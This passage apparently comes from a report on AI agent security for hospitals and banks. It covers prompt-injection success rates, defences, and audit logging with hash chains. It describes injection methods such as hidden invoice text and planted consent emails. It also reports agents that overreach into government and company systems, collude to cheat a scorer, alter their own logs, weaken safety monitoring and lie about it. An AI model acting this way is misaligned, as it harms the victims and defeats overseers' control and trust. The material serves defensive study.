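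Chen and colleagues built working imitations of more than 50 services, including PayPal and Gmail, and tested agents in 14 fields. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to improve each attack against a stand-in agent. They kept attacks that had worked and ran them unchanged against eight combinations of model and agent software. They counted an attack as successful only if the simulated service showed that the harm had occurred, for instance that money had moved. The table gives their results for indirect attacks, published in May 2026.

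| Agent software and model | Finance | Medical | All 14 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 19.1% | 17.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 62.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 26.2% | 48.2% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 65.9% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 47.2% | 46.7% |
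| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 60.0% | 49.1% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight agents were easier to control in medical tasks than in financial ones. The gap was largest for Claude Code, whose 7.1% rate in finance would have led a hospital to badly underestimate its risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents are more careful when a task obviously involves money, and they found message-based services more vulnerable than payment services. The attacks in the two fields also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

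The software around the model also affected the results. With GPT-5.2, attacks on financial tasks succeeded 40.4% of the time in one framework and 26.2% in another, while attacks on medical tasks succeeded at almost the same rate in both.

Chen and colleagues selected attacks that had already beaten one agent, so these rates do not measure how often a typical malicious email would work. But the researchers did not adapt the attacks to each new target, which a determined criminal would do. When they asked agents for the same harmful actions without disguise, almost all refused. The agents recognised the actions as harmful, and the attacks worked by making those actions look like part of the job.

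Some agents carried out the harmful action and refused it afterwards. Chen and colleagues think this happened because the agents sent several tool calls in one batch, before considering what each would do. An operator who read only the final message would conclude that the agent had blocked the attack.

### Developers' own figures

Developers publish the results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. VentureBeat reports that the success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. None of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment, but repeated attempts often worked when the agent operated software through its screen. The later figures in the table come from The Decoder, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and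 *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

| Model, 2026 | Indirect attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | On-screen software, first attempt | 17.8% |
| | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| | The same, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
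| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's own tests | 2.87% |

After 200 attempts, 21.4% of attacks against Opus 4.6 still had not succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts. Successful attacks cluster in certain situations, much as agents' ordinary mistakes cluster in difficult tasks.

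Attack success rates are falling. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, had a rate of 5.5% on the Gray Swan test, and Anthropic reported that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resisting injection. But even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own tests, not the chance of a real breach.

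GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, but its failure rate was almost 300 times higher when the instructions arrived in outside material. An agent that reads invoices or referral letters is exposed to such indirect attacks all day.

These low figures are hard to compare with the much higher ones from Chen and colleagues. The models are newer, but the tests also differ, and the developers ran most of them on their own products. The tests are getting harder, too. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained a model to invent attacks. OpenAI can then train its models against the attacks that succeed. Criminals can also automate their attacks, so today's scores may not hold against next year's attacks.

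### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent with no payment tool can't pay anyone, whatever instructions it reads. This defence works equally well when the model has been completely deceived, because ordinary software enforces the limits. It also limits the damage from a malicious add-on or a stolen agent login.

The case for limiting an agent's access rests mostly on design arguments. Li and colleagues argue for explicit permission boundaries and isolation from other systems, but they do not measure how many attacks these would prevent. Chen and colleagues tested the weaker alternative, writing warnings into the agent's instructions, and found that sophisticated attacks still succeeded. They concluded that strong protection needs controls outside the model.

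Tight permissions make an agent less useful, since it has to stop whenever a task needs something unexpected. They also can't prevent misuse of the permissions that remain. An accounts agent already has every permission an attacker needs to redirect a £4,000 invoice. A rule that the agent may pay only accounts on an approved list would stop this, but it would also cause a delay each time a supplier really changes banks.

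### Separating trusted from untrusted text

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in outside material, and this need not make it much less useful. Chen and colleagues found that agents' resistance to takeover was mostly unrelated to how well they did ordinary work. Claude Code completed 80.8% of harmless tasks and was among the hardest for an outsider to control, while the Gemini agent completed 87.0% and was the easiest.

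Another approach is to screen the text before the agent uses it. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) compares several ways of doing this for medical systems. Some detectors flag the whole record, and the system then gives no answer for that patient. If such a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless records, staff at a clinic that handles 2,000 records a day would have to deal with 20 by hand every day, even when there were no attacks. A more selective tool removes only the suspicious passage, which lets the agent still answer but could delete a genuine clinical request.

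*The Model Knows Better* also describes a checker that tests whether a statement in the record fits medical knowledge and the patient's observations. In its example, a record shows that a mother has a detectable viral load. The checker accepts the conclusion that her newborn is at high risk and rejects a planted note that contradicts it. The checker doesn't need to recognise the note as an attack, so clever wording should help the attacker less. The method only works when there is independent knowledge to check against, though. A model's general knowledge can't show whether a supplier's new account number is genuine, so a bank needs its own verified register.

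A stricter design, one of Mostafavi's proposed defences, divides the work between two models. The first reads the outside material but has no tools, and the second has the tools but sees only what the first passes on. If the first may pass on only an amount, a date and an account number, a planted sentence never reaches the model that can act, though a false account number still can. The extra model adds cost and delay, and the fixed format suits invoices better than referral letters, where important information may be in an unexpected sentence.

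In the Opus 4.6 tests, added safeguards of this general kind reduced an attacker's chance of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, but the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed.

### Confirming risky actions

An operator can require a person to approve risky actions, such as a payment to a new account or a change of dose. Reviewers often miss bad requests, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed, and an attacker can make this more likely. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes several ways to do so, based on how such systems work rather than on measured effects. One is to time a dangerous request for a busy period, when reviewers approve without looking closely.

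The approval screen can also omit details the reviewer needs. A reviewer may see "Update customer record" when the actual request changes a live database directly. If several agents share a job, each may ask for approval separately, so nobody sees the whole sequence. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker can submit one on a Friday evening, when reviewers are likely to be away. Refusing by default is safer, but it also delays genuine prescriptions over the weekend.

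The user's approval has to come from a source the attacker can't write to. In another test attack, Chen and colleagues planted an invented email thread in which the user seemed to have agreed to share confidential data. The agent took this as consent and sent the data. If the records software had required approval to come directly from the user's login, the thread would have made no difference.

### Why good prevention still leaves a need for detection

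Suppose an attacker sends a planted instruction to 100 hospitals, and each hospital's agent has a 2.87% chance of following it, the rate for GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. If the outcomes are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one agent follows the instruction. If all the hospitals use the same model, it may be that no agent follows the first version, but the attacker can easily reword it, and a version that works on one agent may work on many. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

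Better models provide no protection against an attacker who has the manager's password, and little against a malicious add-on that copies data without involving the model. A successful injection may cause no visible fault, because the agent can complete both its assigned task and the attacker's.

Detection can also improve prevention, because attackers usually fail before they succeed. Against Opus 4.6, an attacker had a 17.8% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a much higher chance after 200 attempts. An operator who notices the early failures can block the sender, check what else the agent read from the same source, and warn other institutions before the attacker finds a version that works.

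## When agents have entered or been used against real systems, who noticed?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get past one Australian health agency's access controls, then got into another agency's website. OpenAI noticed neither attempt for almost eight weeks. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October thieves used an in-house AI tool while robbing the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Enough dates are public to work out roughly how long each incident went undetected, who identified those responsible and when the people affected heard about it.

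### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. One of these sites publishes statistics on matters such as spending and is run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Gibson (2026) reproduces much of the company's statement in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

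OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task, which was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that did not have all the safeguards of its public products. When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it gained access to non-public parts of the portal and went through source code and system information looking for it. OpenAI had not authorised this and nothing suggests an outsider was involved, so the agent itself overreached. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

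The table gives the sequence in Australian Eastern time. Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released in November. The date the agency first contacted OpenAI comes from the Guardian, via Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date, 2026 | Event |
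|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and reports it to the national cyber security centre |
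| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach |

The public heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice and another 29 to tell Services Australia, and the last 14 passed inside the Australian government. (Some reports give 84 days between breach and email instead of 83, because they combine an American date with an Australian one.)

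OpenAI had held the evidence since June but had no reason to look at it. After the Hugging Face break-in, it began to review earlier activity, which according to Information Age meant searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without that break-in, OpenAI might not have found the earlier incident. Services Australia did not discover the breach itself, and the released emails suggest that it began investigating only when its staff read OpenAI's message.

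According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email it sent was only five paragraphs long and seems to have contained a serious error. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that there was no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. But OpenAI's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords.

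The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the official transcript, records that he raised both objections with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI admitted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). But the government was also slow, as Services Australia took 12 days to contact OpenAI, whose email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

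At the press conference, a journalist asked whether a foreign state or someone else was behind the agent. The agency's own records were unlikely to show this, because a web server can log the requests it receives but not the task that led to them. For example, Services Australia could establish for itself that the agent had written files to an internal server, but it needed OpenAI to explain that the agent had been looking for spending on skin medicines.

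### Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still assessing the damage. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises both, and the table uses its dates for OpenAI.

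| Date, July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Its agents begin the main part of the attack |
| 11–13 | The intrusion peaks over a weekend | |
| 13–16 | Detects the intrusion and responds | |
| 16 | Publishes its disclosure, with the model behind the attack still unknown | |
| 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | An internal monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
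| 20 | | Finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | | Accepts responsibility in public |

Hugging Face therefore took between five and eight days to notice the main attack after it started. OpenAI got an alert after eleven days and confirmed it after twelve. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its monitoring had failed to warn the researchers running the test.

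Hugging Face already used a language model to separate real signs of trouble from routine noise in its security data. The company discovered the break-in because several signs occurred together. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

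The investigation nearly stalled because Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from being sent outside the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one. A bank that planned to investigate with the same hosted model it uses for office work could have its requests blocked during an attack.

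Hugging Face correctly worked out from its log that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the whole attack. It could not tell which model the agents used, but it considered either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a downloadable one with no restrictions. Both possibilities assume a human attacker. As far as the published evidence shows, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The log of an agent that is overreaching can look just like the log of an agent that a criminal controls.

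The explanation was in OpenAI's records. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning about what to do next. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which may be impossible. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they could produce the answer to any exercise without solving it. But they reasoned that the automatic scorer might detect the cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

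OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the period when OpenAI noticed the attack, and the dates of its alert and confirmation come only from its own report. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The company calls the attack unintended, and overreach is by far the most likely cause. But the agents had been told to hack, and without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI told them where to stop.

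Some of the agents also began altering the logs of their own actions to fool the scorer. Anyone who investigates an agent using records it can edit may be misled, and that risk depends on how the records are stored and protected. The reviewers could still reconstruct much of what happened, and Hugging Face had its own separate log.

An agent's account of its own actions can also be unreliable. ABC News reported that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. An agent's denial therefore needs to be checked against other records.

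### Binance

Hackers spent months getting into Binance's systems, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), and stole cryptocurrency worth $6.34 billion on 29 October. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists the main elements of the attack as a sham interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record.

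Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the thieves controlled engineers' computers for months and that the unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours. A loss of $6.34 billion over that time is about $26 million a minute, compared with about $10 million a minute at Knight Capital. If the thieves withdrew money at a steady rate, Binance would have lost about $1.6 billion even if it had stopped them after an hour. Radar Digital puts the amount blocked at $2.85 billion. By 3 November, five days after the theft, Binance had published its explanation, and its co-chief executive Richard Teng said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets.

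This was external control, since the thieves had no right to use the tool. They seem to have reached it through authorized users' computers, which is closer to a stolen login than to a prompt injection. If so, the tool's log might show only an engineer making requests. The "internal AI tool" also may not have been an agent. If it only answered questions about how Binance's systems fitted together, the thieves may have used those answers to plan the theft and then moved the money themselves.

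Accounts differ on how much the tool mattered. Radar Digital says the attackers used it to reach the wallet systems, where Binance keeps its cryptocurrency. That would make the tool necessary to the theft. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that the other steps needed no AI and that the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool the thieves could use.

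These views are partly compatible, because thieves can find a new kind of tool on a victim's computer and still commit an ordinary theft. They differ over what would have happened without the tool. Thieves with months of access to engineers' computers might have reached the wallets anyway, only more slowly. The answer depends largely on whether the tool had permission to open systems that the engineers could not. If it did, it gave the thieves new access. Otherwise, it probably saved them time.

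Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers. This is weak evidence that the engineers' accounts were the main weakness, because any company would cancel those credentials after such a theft. A record of which requests to the wallet systems came through the tool would be better evidence. The account of the theft also comes mostly from Binance, which has some reason to present its attackers as unusually sophisticated.

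### Detection times compared

Unless otherwise noted, the table counts days from the first entry for the Medicare portal, from the start of the main attack for Hugging Face, and from the theft for Binance.

| Case | Cause | Who held the records | Days to detection | Days to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Overreach | OpenAI (task and actions), Services Australia (server) | Up to 54, by OpenAI | 83, OpenAI to Services Australia |
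| Hugging Face | Overreach | Hugging Face (attack log), OpenAI (transcripts) | 5–8, by Hugging Face; 11, by OpenAI | 8, Hugging Face to the public; 13, OpenAI to the public |
| Binance | External control | Binance | Months from the first compromise; withdrawals ran for nearly 4 hours | 5 or fewer, Binance to the public |

Hugging Face may have had better security than Services Australia, but it also had much more to notice. The intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* (2026), and hundreds of agents took part. The agent's visit to the Medicare portal seems to have lasted about an hour, before dawn, on a site that exists to answer requests for data. A hospital is probably more likely to detect a swarm of agents than a single agent that takes a few files and leaves.

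Both victims of overreach could see what had happened to their systems, but only OpenAI could explain why. A hospital or bank could be in either position. If another organisation's agent breaks into its systems, it will have its own logs but will need the other organisation to come forward. If its own agent breaks into a supplier's system, it will have the agent's instructions and transcripts but may first hear of the problem from the supplier. In the Binance case, one company owned both the tool and the systems the tool helped to open, so the company did not have to wait for anyone else's records.

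Both cases of overreach also began with an obstacle. The Medicare agent couldn't find a figure, and Albanese said that it met repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. In the Hugging Face case, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22% of the exercises. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time to work on it. Repeated refusals may therefore be a useful early sign of overreach, just as failed attempts can be an early sign of an outside attack. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had already failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If someone at OpenAI had looked into that failure at once, they might have stopped the agent before it moved on.

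### How far the three cases can be generalised

These cases show that a developer with large resources can fail to notice for weeks that its agent has entered a government system. They also show that a victim can detect an attack before the agents' owner does, yet still be unable to tell whose agents they were, and that thieves can exploit a company's own AI tool.

The incidents in the table can't show how long detection typically takes, because the sample leaves out incidents that nobody has detected or that the organisations involved kept private. The longest delays are the most likely to be missing. For example, if an agent's intrusion in June 2026 takes two years to discover, it is still unknown. The table may therefore make detection look faster than it usually is. Publicity could have the opposite effect, since a scandal about a three-month delay gets more coverage than an alert that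 worked within a minute.

In all three cases, the first unauthorised access went unnoticed for days or longer. Even if the cases were a random sample, this could be true of as few as 37% of incidents, at 95% confidence. The cases are also not independent, because two involve the same developer and one came to light through the review that followed the other.

The three settings were also unusual, and none involved a hospital's or bank's own agent doing the job it was installed for. OpenAI's agents were running in internal tests with reduced safeguards, some with far more computing effort than its customers can buy. The Medicare portal held statistics and was not used to treat patients. Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange, where a thief can move very large sums without going through a bank.

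*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, who argues that if one of the best-resourced AI companies can't see what its agent is doing to someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either, unless they have dedicated monitoring. This is a sensible precaution but a less certain prediction, because OpenAI had to search billions of runs, while a hospital with one agent that renews prescriptions might have a few hundred a day to check. The hospital would also have far fewer people who knew what to look for, though.

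Other developers' reviews could give a better idea of how common such incidents are. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched its own transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings with the country's government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That is some evidence that not every developer has had a similar incident, but Anthropic was reviewing itself, and the result covers only one country's government. First counts can also be too low. OpenAI's email of 10 September concerned one agency, its statement of 28 September covered four, and by 10 October it had given notice of a sixth government site.

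## What must an agent's record contain, and how is it protected?

Only OpenAI's own records could show why its agent had entered the Medicare portal. Operators have to choose what to record before anything goes wrong, because investigators can rarely recover a detail that nobody kept.

### One payment and its log

Suppose the hospital's accounts agent receives an invoice for £4,000 of surgical gloves. A thief has altered it on the way, adding new bank details for the supplier in white text on a white background. The agent reads the hidden text and pays the thief. The hospital lets the agent pay up to £5,000 without approval, so nobody checks the payment. The log might contain these entries.

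| Time | Principal | Data read and its source | Tool call with arguments | Policy decision | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Accounts manager | "Pay this week's invoices", typed by the manager | None | None | None | Task begins |
| 09:02 | Accounts manager | Invoice, attached to an email from outside the hospital | Open file (318) | Allowed | Not required | File opened |
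| 09:03 | Accounts manager | Glove order, from the purchasing database | Find order (77) | Allowed | Not required | Amounts match |
| 09:04 | Accounts manager | Account ending 4471, from file 318 | Pay (£4,000, account ending 4471) | Allowed, under £5,000 | Not required | Paid |

An investigator could work out the cause from these entries. The manager told the agent to pay the week's invoices but gave no account number, and the agent used a number from a file from outside the hospital. If the hospital kept that file exactly as it arrived, the investigator could open it and find the hidden text.

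Without the column for the data and its source, the log would still show who set the task, how much the agent paid, when, and that the sum was within its limit, but not where the account number came from. The investigator could not tell from the log alone whether the payment resulted from an authorised instruction, external control or overreach. They could still search file 318 for the number, but only if the hospital had kept the file.

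The source column is also the hardest to fill in. Software around the model can record which files it opened, but *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that logs usually show what each step did, not what it relied on. The link between the invoice and the payment therefore has to be inferred. This is easy for an account number, because a program can search everything the agent read for the same digits, but much harder for a judgement, such as the agent's decision to treat an invoice as urgent. The operator could ask the agent for its source, but an agent's written reasoning may not be a reliable guide to why it acted.

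Published lists of what to record differ. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises guidance that recommends recording the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data involved and their sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check and a protected timestamp. The guidance also recommends that the system create each entry when the event happens. A summary that the agent writes at the end of a task could leave out a failed attempt or misstate the order of events. Sharif (2026) proposes a common file format in *Agent Audit Trail*, with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a level of trust.

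A standard can also require too little. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a draft on agent identity called AIMS. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the accounts agent requested a payment, but not to whom.

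### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor has to be able to state afterwards, and derive five conditions that a record must meet.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the accounts log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a payment without the account number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out an earlier attempt that the payment limit blocked |
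| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It leaves out the source of the account number |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent but not the manager who set the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Anyone in the accounts office can edit it |

Action recoverability has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary details the log keeps for those actions. If a log lists all of 100 payments but keeps only two of the five details an auditor needs for each, it has 100% coverage and 40% fidelity. If it lists only 60 of the payments but keeps all five details, it has 60% coverage and 100% fidelity. A vendor that advertises "complete" logs might mean full coverage or full fidelity.

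Lifecycle coverage means recording the stages of a task, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose the accounts agent tries to pay £8,000, the limit blocks it, and it then sends two payments of £4,000. A log of only successful actions would show two ordinary payments, so the log must include the blocked attempt to show that the agent got round its limit. When a log contains no approval, it can also be hard to tell whether nobody gave one or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need to mark where each stage starts and ends, but they treat this as an open problem.

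Responsibility attribution requires the log to connect the action to every link in the delegation chain, from the software that made the payment back to the person who set the task. Evidence integrity has four levels. At the lowest, people can change entries without leaving a trace. At the second, the storage system only allows additions. The third adds a hash chain, and the fourth adds digital signatures. The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, since a detailed log is of little use if the person under investigation could have rewritten it.

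Nian and colleagues let each operator set the threshold for each measure and give no guidance on how to set it. A hospital could therefore set very low thresholds and still call its logs auditable. A regulator that adopted the framework would have to set the thresholds itself.

### How one missing field defeats a whole class of rules

Nian and colleagues also prove that, for a rule a computer can check, the log can show whether the agent complied only if the entries for the relevant steps together contain every field the rule needs. If even one field is missing from all of those entries, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated".

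Suppose the hospital has a rule that the agent may pay only account numbers it took from the supplier register. To check compliance, the log must record both the account paid and the source of the number. Without the source, the hospital cannot tell from the log whether the glove payment or any other payment followed the rule, and adding more entries of the same kind would not help. It also cannot check other rules about sources, such as a ban on acting on bank details in emails, or a requirement for approval after the agent opens a file from an unknown sender.

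Nian and colleagues describe this as "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. In practice, an auditor can sometimes tell that a payment broke a rule without a record of where the agent got the account number. If a rule limits payments to £5,000 and to accounts from the register, a payment of £6,000 breaks it whatever the source. Other records can also provide the answer. If the account ending 4471 was never on the register, the agent cannot have found it there, so the payment broke the rule. But this would not show whether the manager, a thief or the agent had supplied the number.

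A hospital may want to make a broader claim, for example that every payment in March went to an account on the register. Zhao shows that a single well-documented breach is enough to contradict such a claim, while supporting it requires evidence that the hospital captured every payment and that each one followed the rule. Incomplete logs may therefore be enough to show that a payment broke the rule, but not that every payment followed it.

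### How well tested the idea is

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools they developed themselves. The first scans an agent's source code without running it. It produced 617 security findings in six well-known open-source projects and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends them without checking it.

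These findings are security weaknesses, not gaps in logs. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The tool placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence category. A later version of the tool produced 680 findings in the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them (90%) as likely false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its add-ons, so the rate may be much lower for the six projects. Still, raw counts from this kind of scan can be far too high. None of the six was a commercial product of the kind a hospital or bank would buy.

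The second tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set compiled by the researchers and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a weak argument against keeping such records.

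The 48 blocked attacks are only limited evidence of security. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, up to 6% of attacks could still get through, at 95% confidence, and attackers who knew about Aegis would try to get round it. It is also unclear whether Aegis would have stopped the glove payment, since the call contains only an ordinary amount and an account number. False alarms would add up over a long task. If they were independent, an agent making 27 tool calls, about as many as PhysicianBench tasks needed, would have a 28% chance of at least one.

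The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It slightly shifts each agent's word choices as the agent writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the right keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method matched 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 21.5–24.5% on agent-level attribution, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, but the other methods scored far below that, which suggests that the test used a stricter measure than the share of correct guesses.

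This method must be in place before the agents write anything, and it recognises only the agents that use it. It might show which agent wrote "approved" in a message, but not who planted the bank details in the invoice. It also cannot check rules or repair an altered log. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a working system, so it is unknown how often a log that met all five conditions would lead an auditor to the right answer.

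### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the entry at position i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The system that Shaw (2026) tests in *No Decision Without a Record* uses SHA-256, a standard hash function whose fingerprints are written as 64 characters. The last three entries of the accounts log would form a chain like this, with shortened, invented fingerprints.

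| Position | Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open file 318, from an outside email | H(start, entry 1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | Find order 77, amounts match | H(7c1e, entry 2) | b2a9 |
| 3 | Pay £4,000 to account ending 4471 | H(b2a9, entry 3) | 04f6 |

Suppose a clerk who is helping the thief edits entry 1 so that the file appears to come from the supplier register. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets a different fingerprint for entry 1, say e83d instead of 7c1e, which reveals the edit. If the clerk replaces 7c1e with e83d, the fingerprint of entry 2 no longer matches, because it was calculated from 7c1e. Removing entry 2 also causes a mismatch, because the fingerprint of entry 3 was calculated from b2a9.

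### What a hash chain misses

Someone who controls the whole log can edit entry 1 and then recalculate every later fingerprint, which produces a valid chain that begins with a false entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, acknowledges that the system's chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by an administrator.

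Removing entries from the end of a chain is even easier. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain that looks exactly like the log of an agent that has not paid yet.

Entries can also go missing without anyone removing them. Shaw configured a database to report each decision as saved slightly before writing it to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the system had already sent out, and every chain still passed its checks. For an accounts agent, each lost decision could have approved a payment that then left no trace.

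Shaw's main design avoids this by storing each decision safely before sending it. If it can't store a decision, it refuses to answer. In 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, it lost no decision it had sent. It handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, or about 5 million a day, which should be plenty for a hospital's accounts office. Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop, did not test for power failure, and assumed the operator was honest.

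Even a complete log of decisions does not show which actions the agent took. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer although the log held a decision for each, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the caller's two-second deadline. An entry marked "allowed" may therefore refer to a payment that the agent never made.

A chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If an agent falsely writes that the manager approved a payment, the chain only ensures that nobody changes that statement later. No calculation on a log can reveal a payment that the agent never entered. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

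### Signatures, outside custody and a second record

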